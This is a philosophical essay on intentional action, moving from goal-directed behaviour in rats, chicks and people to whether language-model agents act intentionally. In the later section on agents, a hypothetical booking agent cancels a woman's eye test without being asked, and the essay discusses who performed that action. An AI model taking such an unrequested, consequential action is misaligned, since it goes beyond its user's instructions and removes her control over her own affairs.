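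A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A mouse passes five junctions in a maze. Each has four exits, only one of which leads towards some cheese, and the mouse takes that exit every time. Suppose the hypothesis that it is after the cheese gives each of these moves a probability of 0.9, while a device that chooses at random gives each 0.25. The ratio is

0.9⁵ / 0.25⁵ = 0.59049 / 0.00098 ≈ 605.

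The moves are about 605 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under the alternative. If we had thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, we would now be about 99.8 per cent sure of the goal.

But a random device is easy to beat. Suppose instead that the device has a table of rules, one for each junction, such as "at the first junction, go left". The table that matches the mouse's route gives every move a probability of 1, so it predicts the route better than the goal does, by about 1.7 to 1. With a long enough table, a device can match any behaviour.

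The trouble with the table is that we chose it after seeing the route. There are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible tables for five junctions. If we had considered them all equally likely beforehand, the right one would have had a probability of only 1/1,024, so the hypothesis that the mouse follows some table gives the route the same probability as the random device does. We also chose the goal after seeing the route, but from fewer possibilities. If there were sixteen equally likely goals and only one fits the route, we divide 605 by 16, and the goal hypothesis is still favoured by about 38 to 1.

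Dennett makes the same point about his pictures. A system with a name for every possible picture would need names about as long as the pictures themselves, so sending a picture's name instead of the picture would not make the message much shorter.

If the mouse runs the same route again, the table needs no new rules and improves slightly relative to the goal hypothesis with every move. After seven more perfect runs, it would do better than the goal hypothesis. The table therefore has the advantage when behaviour is routine. The goal hypothesis has the advantage in new situations, because it predicts where the mouse will go even from an unfamiliar part of the maze, whereas the table needs another rule.

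There could still be a table inside. Block's machine has one, and an observer who preferred the shorter explanation would be wrong about how it works. But he would be right that the replies were not accidental, because the programmers chose ones that made sense.

### Changing what an action does

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a different test in *Discovering Agents* (2023). Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. To test a mouse that runs left towards cheese, we can move the cheese to the right, or alter the floor so that running left makes the mouse slide right, and see whether the mouse learns to choose differently.

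An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it would keep closing its switch as the room got colder, even if we rewired the switch to turn on a cooler. But the engineer who built it would have wired it differently if closing the switch had cooled the room, so the thermostat and the engineer together may pass. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test is "relative to a frame", meaning that the result depends on which variables the causal model includes.

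Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a choice to apply each condition. A person's stick might be inside or outside the boundary. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. A system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule has to change. They conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency without choosing a frame of reference, though they leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

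Some frames are better than others, even though Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often represent a goal as a reward for reaching certain outcomes. As Abel and colleagues point out, any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. A zero reward therefore predicts nothing. They mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames, which is essentially Dennett's answer. By that standard, citing gravity is better than saying that a rock wants to roll downhill, and supposing that the night watchman wants nothing would help us predict very little of what he does.

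## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from habit

If ascribing beliefs and desires is a strategy for predicting behaviour, it should sometimes succeed where a stimulus-response account fails. Psychologists have looked for such cases mostly in rats. On the simplest stimulus-response account, which goes back to Edward Thorndike, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it, but the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. On this account, a rat turns left at a junction because food followed that turn in the past, not in order to get food.

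### Routes and turns

Watson had some evidence for this account. In 1908 he and Harvey Carr let rats practise a maze until they ran it fast, and then shortened one of the alleys. Rats ran straight into the end wall, as if they were repeating a series of movements without looking.

In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane taught rats to swim through a flooded maze to food, and then put in a floor so that they could wade. Wading and swimming use different movements, so a rat that had learned only a series of movements would have had to learn the route again. After a brief disturbance, Macfarlane's rats took the correct route with few errors. This counts against the idea that they had learned a chain of muscle movements, but a rat might still have learned to turn left at one junction and right at the next, whatever movements it used to do so.

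Edward Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish (1946) therefore compared learning which way to turn with learning where to go. Their maze was a cross, and rats started from either of two opposite arms. For eight rats the food was always in the same place, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other. Another eight always had to turn the same way, which took them to a different place from each start. All the rats in the place group learned within eight trials. None of the rats in the turning group learned as quickly, and five of them had not learned after 72 trials.

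Other laboratories found that rats learned turns more easily than places, especially where there were few landmarks. Frank Restle reviewed these studies in 1957 and concluded that neither kind of learning is basic, since rats use whichever cues are most helpful. Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) showed that practice matters too. They trained rats from one start only and then tested them from the opposite side. After a week most rats went to the place where the food had been, but after two weeks most made their usual turn, which now took them away from it. When Packard and McGaugh numbed part of the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, the well-practised rats went to the old place again. This showed that the rats still knew where the food had been, even though they had stopped acting on that knowledge.

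None of this shows that a rat goes anywhere because it wants food, since "approach that corner" could be a learned response just as "turn left" could. To find out whether the food matters, experimenters have to change how much the rat wants it.

### Making the food unattractive

Outcome devaluation does this in three steps.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such meals it refuses the pellets.
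3. The rat goes back to the lever, but pressing no longer delivers anything.

The test is informative because the last step withholds the pellets. If pellets still came, the rat might press less because pressing now had a nasty result, as any stimulus-response theorist would expect. Without them, nothing bad has ever followed a press, so the link between lever and pressing is as strong as before, and on Thorndike's account the rat should press as much as ever. If the rat presses because it wants pellets and believes that pressing produces them, it should press less from the start of the test.

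Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats two foods, one for pressing a lever and one that came regardless of what they did. They then used illness to make some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. In a later test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the rats averse to the free food. Illness alone can't explain this difference, since both groups had been ill, and a further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

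The rats combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now disgusting. The test included no food to reinforce or punish pressing, so something in the rat must have connected pressing with that particular food. A behaviourist can say that illness changed the food's power to reinforce, much as Skinner's pigeon stops stretching its neck when it isn't hungry, but without that connection the change could not have affected pressing during the test.

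The experiment also avoids the problem of Anna's umbrella. Bennett (1991) says in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. The experimenters control both in the rat by fixing its information about the lever during training and then changing only its liking for the food.

### When pressing becomes a habit

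The result depends on how much the rat has practised. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned about 100 pellets, but not in rats that had earned 500. The better-trained rats went on pressing for food they would no longer eat. So the same movement can start as a goal-directed action and become a habit, and an observer cannot tell which it is from a single press.

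The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats that earned food after a certain number of presses with rats that earned it for the first press after a certain time. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. This makes sense if devaluation only affects rats that have noticed that pressing more brings more food, since rats in the second group got about the same amount whether they pressed quickly or slowly.

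Long practice does not always produce a habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported this in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues lowered the food's value by making rats less hungry. At first the overtrained rats ignored the change, but in the final experiment even they pressed less after eating more of the pellets while not hungry. Overtraining evidently makes an animal slower to take account of its food's value, but does not always prevent it from doing so.

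### The lever and the food tray

A rat can also behave as though it both wants and doesn't want the same food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then had a single injection that made them ill. In a later test, rats that had not tasted the solution since their illness pressed the lever as much as rats injected too late to put them off it. Rats that had tasted it again pressed less. But both of these groups pushed open the panel to the food tray less often than the late-injected rats.

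A man who was ill after eating oysters might order them again and discover his disgust only when the plate arrives. Rats seem similar, in that the illness makes them averse to the sugar, but they have to taste it again before the aversion affects how much they will work for it. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. Balleine found the same pattern with hunger in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for a new food while full did not press more when hungry unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Hunger affected their visits to the food tray even without that experience.

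Balleine and colleagues ruled out the possibility that pressing a lever and pushing a panel are just different sorts of movement. They made sixteen rats perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Before the illness, the rats that would fall ill at once performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the last 6.9 times, similar to the rates of 5.5 and 6.5 for those whose injection came six hours later. In a half-hour test without sugar the next day, the groups did not differ on the first action (*F* < 1), but the rats that had been ill at once performed the last action less (*F*(1, 14) = 11.9). *F* compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and a value of 11.9 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again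 reduced the first action but not the last.

So different rules applied to the same lever press depending on whether it was the last step before the sugar or an earlier one. This may explain why Robert Rescorla found that a single illness reduced pressing even in rats that had not tasted the food again. His boxes had no panel in front of the food, so pressing was closer to being the last step.

### A test for belief and a test for desire

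In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these findings into two criteria for when we may explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. The behaviour must depend on whether it brings about the outcome (the belief criterion) and on the outcome's current value to the animal (the desire criterion). In *What Behaviour is About* (2005), Chappell similarly takes the hallmark of agency to be recognising the link between a goal and the behaviour that would achieve it.

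Rats' lever pressing can meet both criteria. Devaluation tests whether the pressing depends on a desire for the outcome. To test whether it depends on a belief that pressing produces the outcome, Lynn Hammond (1980) let thirsty rats press for water, then made water equally likely whether or not they pressed. The rats pressed much less, although water still sometimes followed a press.

An animal walking towards food looks like an even plainer case of acting on a belief and a desire, but Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, gives reason to doubt it. He put forty hungry young chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. A device tracked the chick and moved the cup in the same direction. If the cup starts at distance *d* and moves *k* times as far as the chick, then after the chick has walked a distance *x* towards it, the gap is

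*d* + (*k* − 1)*x*.

For control chicks *k* was ½, so each step towards the food closed the gap by half a step. For the others *k* was 2, so each step towards the food widened the gap by one step, and they could reach the food only by walking away from it.

| What moved with the chick | Cup moved half as far | Cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
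| The chick's whole visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The chicks had a hundred trials over ten days, and most of those in the reversed runway kept walking toward the food even though this drove it away. When Hershberger turned the device off, they reached the cup nearly every time. If they had been walking because they believed it would get them to the food, they should have lost that belief during the reversed trials.

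One chick did learn. It stood sideways with its head up, looked at a piece of shiny tape above the cup and sidestepped until the tape was in front of it. It succeeded on all but six of its last sixty trials. But if it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the others.

Hershberger thought that a chick intends to see the food come closer, and that its muscles correct the error automatically, like the target-seeking torpedo of 1943. When the direction of the correction is reversed, the error grows. He also mentions people who show runaway movements when experimenters reverse what they see. A person who draws a star while watching his hand in a mirror knows which way he wants the pencil to go but still moves it the wrong way at first. So persistent failure may come from a fault in the control of movement rather than the lack of a belief. People usually get better at mirror drawing,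 though, whereas most of the chicks didn't learn to walk away from the food.

### Whether the tests are fair

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a belief in isolation. If a rat doesn't respond to devaluation, it may lack the belief or the desire, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. They also thought the tests took too little account of how animals evolved and live. A chick in the wild, for example, never meets food that moves away at twice its own speed. *Cognitive Ethology* (Bekoff and Allen 1997) explains that ethologists prefer to study animals in conditions close to those in which their abilities evolved.

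Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept the point about isolation. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry ought to change how hard they work for sugar solution, but it does so only if they have previously tasted it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats' lever pressing was not intentional. But Heyes and Dickinson think it is too easy to defend explanations by beliefs and desires against every contrary result. People are tempted to explain even sunflowers that way, so there must be conditions under which we give such explanations up. They add that natural conditions are the worst place to look for intentions, because evolution makes unthinking behaviour look sensible there.

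Allen and Bekoff also suggested that the chicks reached the food often enough, on about 30 per cent of trials, to keep believing that approaching it worked. Heyes and Dickinson reply with a pigeon that had learned that a small light meant food and pecked the light. They then arranged for pecking to cancel the food, so the light stopped predicting food and the pigeon stopped pecking. Because the pigeon was no longer pecking, the food came again, the light predicted it, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. The food it got by not pecking restored the pecking, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking worked.

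This answer works well for the pigeon, but it is only an analogy for the chicks, because Hershberger's success rates do not show whether their approaches increased and decreased for the same reason. The tests give better grounds for crediting an animal with a belief and a desire than for denying them. A bare stimulus-response link doesn't explain why an animal passes, but an animal may fail because it acts from habit, because it has poor motor control, or because the experimenters have not found out what it cares about.

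### Habits in people

It is surprisingly hard to make people form habits in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty trained volunteers for one or three days to press buttons for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Volunteers trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it, as overtrained rats do.

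Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 on five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the experiments. In two, people learned to avoid something unpleasant. In another, they learned responses that earned points and then had to withhold the ones that no longer earned any. The other two repeated the 2009 study. One explanation is that volunteers who know the experimenter is watching think about what they are doing, however often they have done it.

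Experimenters can reveal habits by giving people less time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols over four days, then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. People tended to press the old key when they had to respond almost at once, but pressed the correct one when they had a little more time. A habit had formed, but people normally overrode it before it affected their response.

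Habits are easier to see outside the laboratory. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn. Other people ate less when it was stale. The regular popcorn eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn when they were in a meeting room or had to use their non-dominant hand. The researchers did not create these habits, so regular eaters may differ from other people in some further way, but it is hard to see why such a difference would disappear when they switched hands.

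Cinema-goers who failed the devaluation test could still have been eating intentionally. If asked why he was eating stale popcorn, one of them would probably have said "I always have popcorn", not "I wasn't aware I was eating", so in Anscombe's sense he was eating it intentionally. Similarly, the person who presses the old key for a symbol presses the wrong key by mistake, but he is answering the symbol on purpose. Devaluation separates behaviour that depends on the present value of its result from behaviour that does not, which is a narrower distinction than the one between action and mere event.

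### Actions without intentions

Butterfill argues in *Lecture 16* that not all actions involve intentions, using the example of the rat at the food tray. The rat is acting when it enters the tray, but this action is driven by its hunger or disgust and the presence of the sugar, not by any preference it has learned for sugar. Since intentions belong with preferences and beliefs, he concludes that the action involves no intention.

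The experiments support Butterfill's claim that two kinds of motivation guide what a rat does, but they can't support his further conclusion about intention. Searle could say that the rat has an intention in action as it puts its nose in the tray. Butterfill says that a ducking man has an intention on some coherent accounts of intention but not on others. If an account ties intention to what an agent takes its behaviour to achieve, Butterfill's conclusion follows, and the rat is another example, like Frankfurt's spider, of an agent that acts without intention.

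In an earlier paper, *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001), Butterfill argued that the rat at the lever acts for a purpose even though it doesn't understand reasons as reasons. He thinks associations cannot explain why a rat already averse to sugar presses vigorously for it, then stops once it has encountered the sugar again. But Thorndike's account predicts the vigorous pressing, and if pressing delivers the sugar, the rat might stop simply because the sugar punishes pressing. The stronger evidence comes from rats that taste the sugar away from the lever and then press less in a test where no sugar is delivered.

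Even that result may not rule out richer associations. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associative accounts can capture the psychology of belief and desire. In their model, the sight of the lever calls up the idea of pressing, which calls up the idea of sugar. This adds to the tendency to press if sugar is attractive, but not if it has become disgusting. The thought of sugar can also call up the response that used to produce it. Direct links between lever and pressing grow stronger with practice and eventually produce pressing without the idea of sugar.

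This model predicts most of what belief and desire predict, because it contains a counterpart to each. It replaces Thorndike's account, in which the animal learns nothing about the reward, and looks more like a mechanism for simple beliefs and desires than a rival to them. A rival would have to predict the devaluation results without any state that stands for the food. The model may lack the thought that pressing *causes* the food rather than just accompanying it. Hammond's experiment suggests that rats respond to something like this difference, though a theorist could explain the result by supposing that the box itself becomes associated with water and competes with the lever.

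### Intention without language

Descartes thought that animals' lack of language showed that they do not think, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* recounts. Davidson reached a related conclusion with a different argument in *Rational Animals* (1982). He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it can be surprised, which requires grasping that something it believed was false. It therefore needs the concept of belief, which it can have only if it can interpret what others say. On this view, a creature without a language has no beliefs and so does nothing intentionally.

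On this view, the rat in the devaluation experiment shows at most that we can usefully describe it as if it had beliefs. But it is doubtful that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. A rat that finds no water where it expected some can change what it does without thinking "I was wrong". Allen (1995), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, thinks comparisons between species should settle such matters. He describes male vervet monkeys that were gentler with an infant when they could see its mother watching. After they had encountered a one-way mirror a few times, through which she could see them, they spent more time inspecting the mirror than dealing with the infant. They seemed to distinguish being unwatched from only appearing to be unwatched. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it is the right kind of evidence.

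In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley proposes that an animal can have its own reasons for acting in a particular context, such as dealing with its group, without being able to use those reasons in any other. She agrees with Davidson that an agent must be able to make mistakes and that its reasons must be coherent, but thinks an animal can meet both conditions within such a limited context, an "island" of rationality.

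Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, rejects less of Davidson's argument but still counts animals as agents. She grants that they may have no beliefs. But a cockerel crossing the farmyard may have seen a dog, want shade or be trying to get near the hens, and we can say any of this without a "that" clause. For her, an agent can move its body, has some form of subjectivity and states such as wanting and trying, and settles for itself exactly how it will move. She excludes the single-celled paramecium because a few simple equations govern its swimming.

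She supports this with studies of infants. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, as though they expected it to take the shortest way. Children seem to understand goals before they understand beliefs. But this is evidence about our concept of an agent, which the infants seemed to apply even to circles on a screen. It doesn't show which things are agents, and Steward says she is not trying to prove that animals fall under the concept. The devaluation experiments are better evidence that they do, because they show that a state much like wanting affects what rats do.

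These experiments don't show that a rat has a settled plan, since pressing for sugar it wants now requires only a desire and some information. Caroline Raby, Dickinson and colleagues looked for planning in western scrub jays in 2007. Each bird woke on alternate mornings in a room with breakfast or a room without. When the birds unexpectedly had nuts to store one evening, they put more of them in the room without breakfast. Perhaps they had come to associate that room with hunger, and this triggered hoarding. But in another test, each room offered a different food for breakfast, and the birds tended to store in each room the food they would not find there.

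## Whether an artificial system's outputs can be intentional actions

Unlike a scrub jay, which stores nuts for the morning but can't say what it is planning, a language model can write out a sensible plan on request. Philosophers disagree about whether the model performs an action when it writes the plan or carries it out.

A language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. For example, given "To be or not to", the model might give "be" the highest probability (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A program picks a piece, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers first train the network to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

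A chatbot produces nothing until someone types a message. When a model runs as an agent, another program calls it in a loop. The model's output can include commands, such as a web search or a piece of code. The program carries these out and adds the results to the model's input for the next round. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. Agents often get a store of notes, along with instructions to split the task into steps and check the results.

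### Who cancelled the eye test

Suppose a woman asks such an agent to book her a dentist's appointment in June. The only free slot clashes with her eye test, so the agent cancels the eye test through the optician's website, although she never asked it to cancel anything, and then books the dentist.

We can describe the cancellation as an event in the machine, in which the network gave certain text a high probability and a program sent that text to the website. We can also describe it as something the woman did. She typed the request intentionally, so by the accordion effect we may say that she cancelled the test, much as the man at the light switch alerted the prowler. If the agent's makers had trained it to resolve scheduling clashes, we might say that they cancelled the test. Or we can say that the agent cancelled it to make room for the dentist appointment.

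These descriptions can all be true together. Human actions are also events in nerves and muscles, and a manager and her secretary can both play a part in cancelling a meeting. Even if the agent performed no action, the cancellation may not be a mere event, because on Davidson's criterion it may be the woman's own unintentional action. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also the agent's action and, if so, whether it is intentional.

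It isn't obvious what "the agent" refers to. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that a model such as GPT-4, considered as an abstract type, can't cause anything. He takes the agent to be a physical copy running on a server, but allows that there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate agent.

### The man in the room

In John Searle's best-known argument against thinking machines, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and passes back the shapes it lists in reply. With a good enough book, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand any of them. A computer running a program does only what the man does, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

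If Searle is right, the booking agent's symbols have only derived intentionality, meaning they are about dentists only because people use them that way. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the example of a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C. It has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the number means nothing to it. Searle also holds that every action involves an intention. A system whose states represent things only for people has no intentions, so on his view nothing it produces would be its action.

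The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Although Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are agents, they distrust the example because of its scale. They calculate that a person working forty hours a week would need about 500 million years to do by hand what GPT-3 does to summarise a short essay. That is a good reason to doubt that our intuitions about a man with a rulebook carry over to anything so large, but it doesn't show that the larger system understands anything.

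A stronger reply is that a network's internal states, unlike the thermometer's, can have meaning that nobody assigned to them. On one family of theories that Millière and Buckner describe, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it can get that function from evolution or learning. Suppose training has shaped a state in a network to track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the state registers "plural" for a singular subject and the network produces the wrong verb form, the state has misrepresented the subject, whatever the network's users think.

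Predicting text concerns only words, so learning to do it doesn't obviously give any state the function of tracking dentists. Some philosophers answer that later training gives states such functions, because it rewards answers for being true. Dennett holds that human intentionality is derived too, since natural selection designed us. The Chinese room may show that a program alone isn't enough for meaning, but a trained network also has a history, which on these theories bears on whether its states mean anything.

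### Needs that come from within

Barandiaran and Almendros begin by contrasting reaching for a bike with having the wind push you towards it. They hold that a system acts only if it meets three conditions.

1. It produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. It has norms of its own, because some things help to keep it going and others harm it.
3. It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, which it regulates according to those norms.

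A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it needs sugar to survive, and it changes direction to get more. The third condition matters because a nurse can move a patient in ways that serve the patient's needs while the patient does nothing.

A language model fails the first two conditions because people build and maintain it and choose the measure of error used to train it. It partly fails the third because it only responds to prompts, though Barandiaran and Almendros grant that running it in a loop helps. They describe a chatbot as a "library-that-talks", and they would call the cancelled eye test an "operation", meaning a series of occurrences that someone else can interpret as leading to an end.

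Survival can't be the only source of norms, since a hunger striker acts on purpose and against his bodily needs. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this by saying that people are also networks of habits that sustain themselves through what they do, so a philosopher can struggle over a sentence because she thinks of herself as a philosopher. But other people do much to shape our habits through upbringing and schooling. If goals can come from outside and become a person's own, we need a further reason to think that training could never do the same for a machine. They can answer that a model's habits, unlike a person's, don't sustain themselves, which is true of a model whose network stays the same between conversations.

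Their conditions also concern agency in general, not intentional action. Few people would say that the bacterium intends to find sugar, and Steward doesn't count even the paramecium as an agent. An artificial system's failure to meet the conditions rules out intentional action only if every intentional agent must first be an agent in the way a living thing is.

### Sampling and choosing

A model can give different answers to the same question because the program often picks the next piece of text at random. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice. Someone who makes a promise commits herself to keeping it, and can later recognise that she has broken it. In one conversation a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep promises, and in another a defence of breaking them. Keshet thinks it has no capacity to reconcile the two. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning.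 They may produce several answers and select the most frequent one, but they don't treat any of them as supported by reasons.

He is right that randomness doesn't turn an output into a choice, but it doesn't rule out choice either. In Schurger's model of the brain, noise largely determines when a person flexes his wrist, yet he still flexes it on purpose. Engineers can remove the randomness by making the system always output the most probable piece of text, but this wouldn't tell us whether the agent cancelled the eye test intentionally.

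Keshet's case therefore depends on how the network arrives at its probabilities. He says it uses statistical patterns and doesn't evaluate reasons. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model does nothing but predict text from the fact that it was trained to do so. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but a rat presses a lever to get sugar. A description of a network's training can't settle whether anything in the trained network works like weighing reasons.

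### Telling someone something

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (Tiehen 2026) argues for the narrower conclusion in its title. Speech acts are things people do in speaking, such as informing, promising and warning. On an account that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, a woman who tells her sister that the dentist has moved intends her sister to believe it, and to believe it partly because her sister recognises that intention.

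1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. To have a theory of mind, meaning a grasp of other people's mental states, is to have a causal theory.
3. So language models have no theory of mind.
4. Speech acts require intentions about the hearer's mind, and so require a theory of mind.
5. So language models perform no speech acts.

For the first premise he draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes knowing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if we changed one of them. A falling barometer goes with rain, for example, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain.

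To the objection that language models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, Tiehen replies that they use a different mechanism from ours and lack a form of behaviour we should expect if they had a theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics often found the standard tests and their answers in the training data, and compares models to a rock-paper-scissors player who correctly predicts rock and then plays scissors. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls the results mixed, since models sometimes do better than people but are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

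The first premise is less convincing for agents than for chatbots. An agent that runs a command and receives the result gets evidence of what its interventions cause, as well as of which things usually occur together. It might still fail to use that evidence well, but we can't conclude in advance that it will fail just because it learned from text.

Not everyone draws the line where Tiehen does. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), some philosophers think language models can't perform any speech acts, while others think they may be capable of assertions only. Even if Tiehen is right, it doesn't follow that a model does nothing intentionally, because an intentional action needn't be a speech act. A rat that presses a lever for sugar isn't telling anyone anything, and an AI agent that deletes a file may not be either.

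### A player with one desire

Frankish also denies that language models inform or advise anyone, but without relying on a claim about causation. He deliberately adopts Dennett's theory, the kind most favourable to them. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv. It then gave fitting answers to less direct questions, such as whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and where Sally should go if she wants to see where Balzac, her favourite author, married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By this standard, the model has millions of beliefs.

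Frankish finds much less reason to ascribe desires to a language model than to ascribe beliefs. Dennett tells us to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish thinks a language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or comforting people. A chess computer doesn't play for fun or to pass the time, so we should ascribe to it at most a desire to play chess. A language model, he says, wants only to play "the chat game", in which the aim is to give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Its replies are intentional actions, but only as moves in this game. He describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

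This is plausible for a chatbot but less so for the booking agent. Frankish says we may ascribe more desires to people because what they say is connected with everything else they do. The agent's text is also connected with what happens on the optician's website. To predict that it will cancel the eye test, we need to ascribe to it the goal of booking the dentist, since ascribing a desire to keep up its side of a conversation would be of little help. Frankish allows for instrumental desires, so he could say that this goal merely serves the desire to play, but the agent would still have cancelled the test in order to book the dentist.

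### Learning what leads to what

The case for artificial agency can start with learning rather than language. Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action when thought governs it, and that this requires learning. When a bird sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state. If the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state, partly because the state indicates red pellets. So what the state indicates helps to explain why it causes pecking. This offers Davidson some help with Kim's worry that what a mental state is about may not matter to what it causes.

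Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's theory is too broad. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to respond to pictures of pandas in the way the theory describes, but it isn't pursuing anything. In training, it received the right label after each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a score instead of the right answer, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. One common method keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the system adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

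*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the reward just received, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose that in a game, one door gives 1 point and ends the round. The other door gives nothing, but leads to a button worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it takes the second door, the error is 0, so the estimate for that door stays at 0. It then presses the button, the error is 10, and the estimate for the button rises to 5. The next time it takes the second door, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for that door rises to 2.25. This is more than the 1 point the first door gives, so the system now ranks the second door higher because of what it leads to.

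Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and holds that systems capable of it are minimal agents. Learning to predict text doesn't meet his standard because, as in AlexNet's training, the network is shown the right answer each time and its guesses don't affect what it sees next. But engineers also train some models by having them write long chains of steps and rewarding the better chains. A model trained this way seems to qualify as a minimal agent if the training credits earlier steps for making later success possible.

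Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. They combine a prediction of an action's outcome with an estimate of that outcome's value, as rats seem to do in devaluation tests.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this falls short of acting for reasons, which requires that the reasons belong to the system itself. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different goals, and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He is right to leave open whether a system could act for reasons without these abilities, because if reflection were necessary, rats and toddlers would never do so.

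Dung treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency. The others are pursuing goals, starting to act without prompting, affecting the world without help, and planning. A system can score high on some and low on others. A chatbot doesn't start without a prompt, and it affects the world only through its readers. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with his eyes, has little power to affect the world directly but scores high on the other four. These scores describe the differences between systems better than a single line between agents and non-agents would, but they don't show which of a system's outputs are intentional. A person who scores high on all five dimensions still hiccups without intending to, and we couldn't tell from the booking agent's scores whether it cancelled the eye test intentionally.

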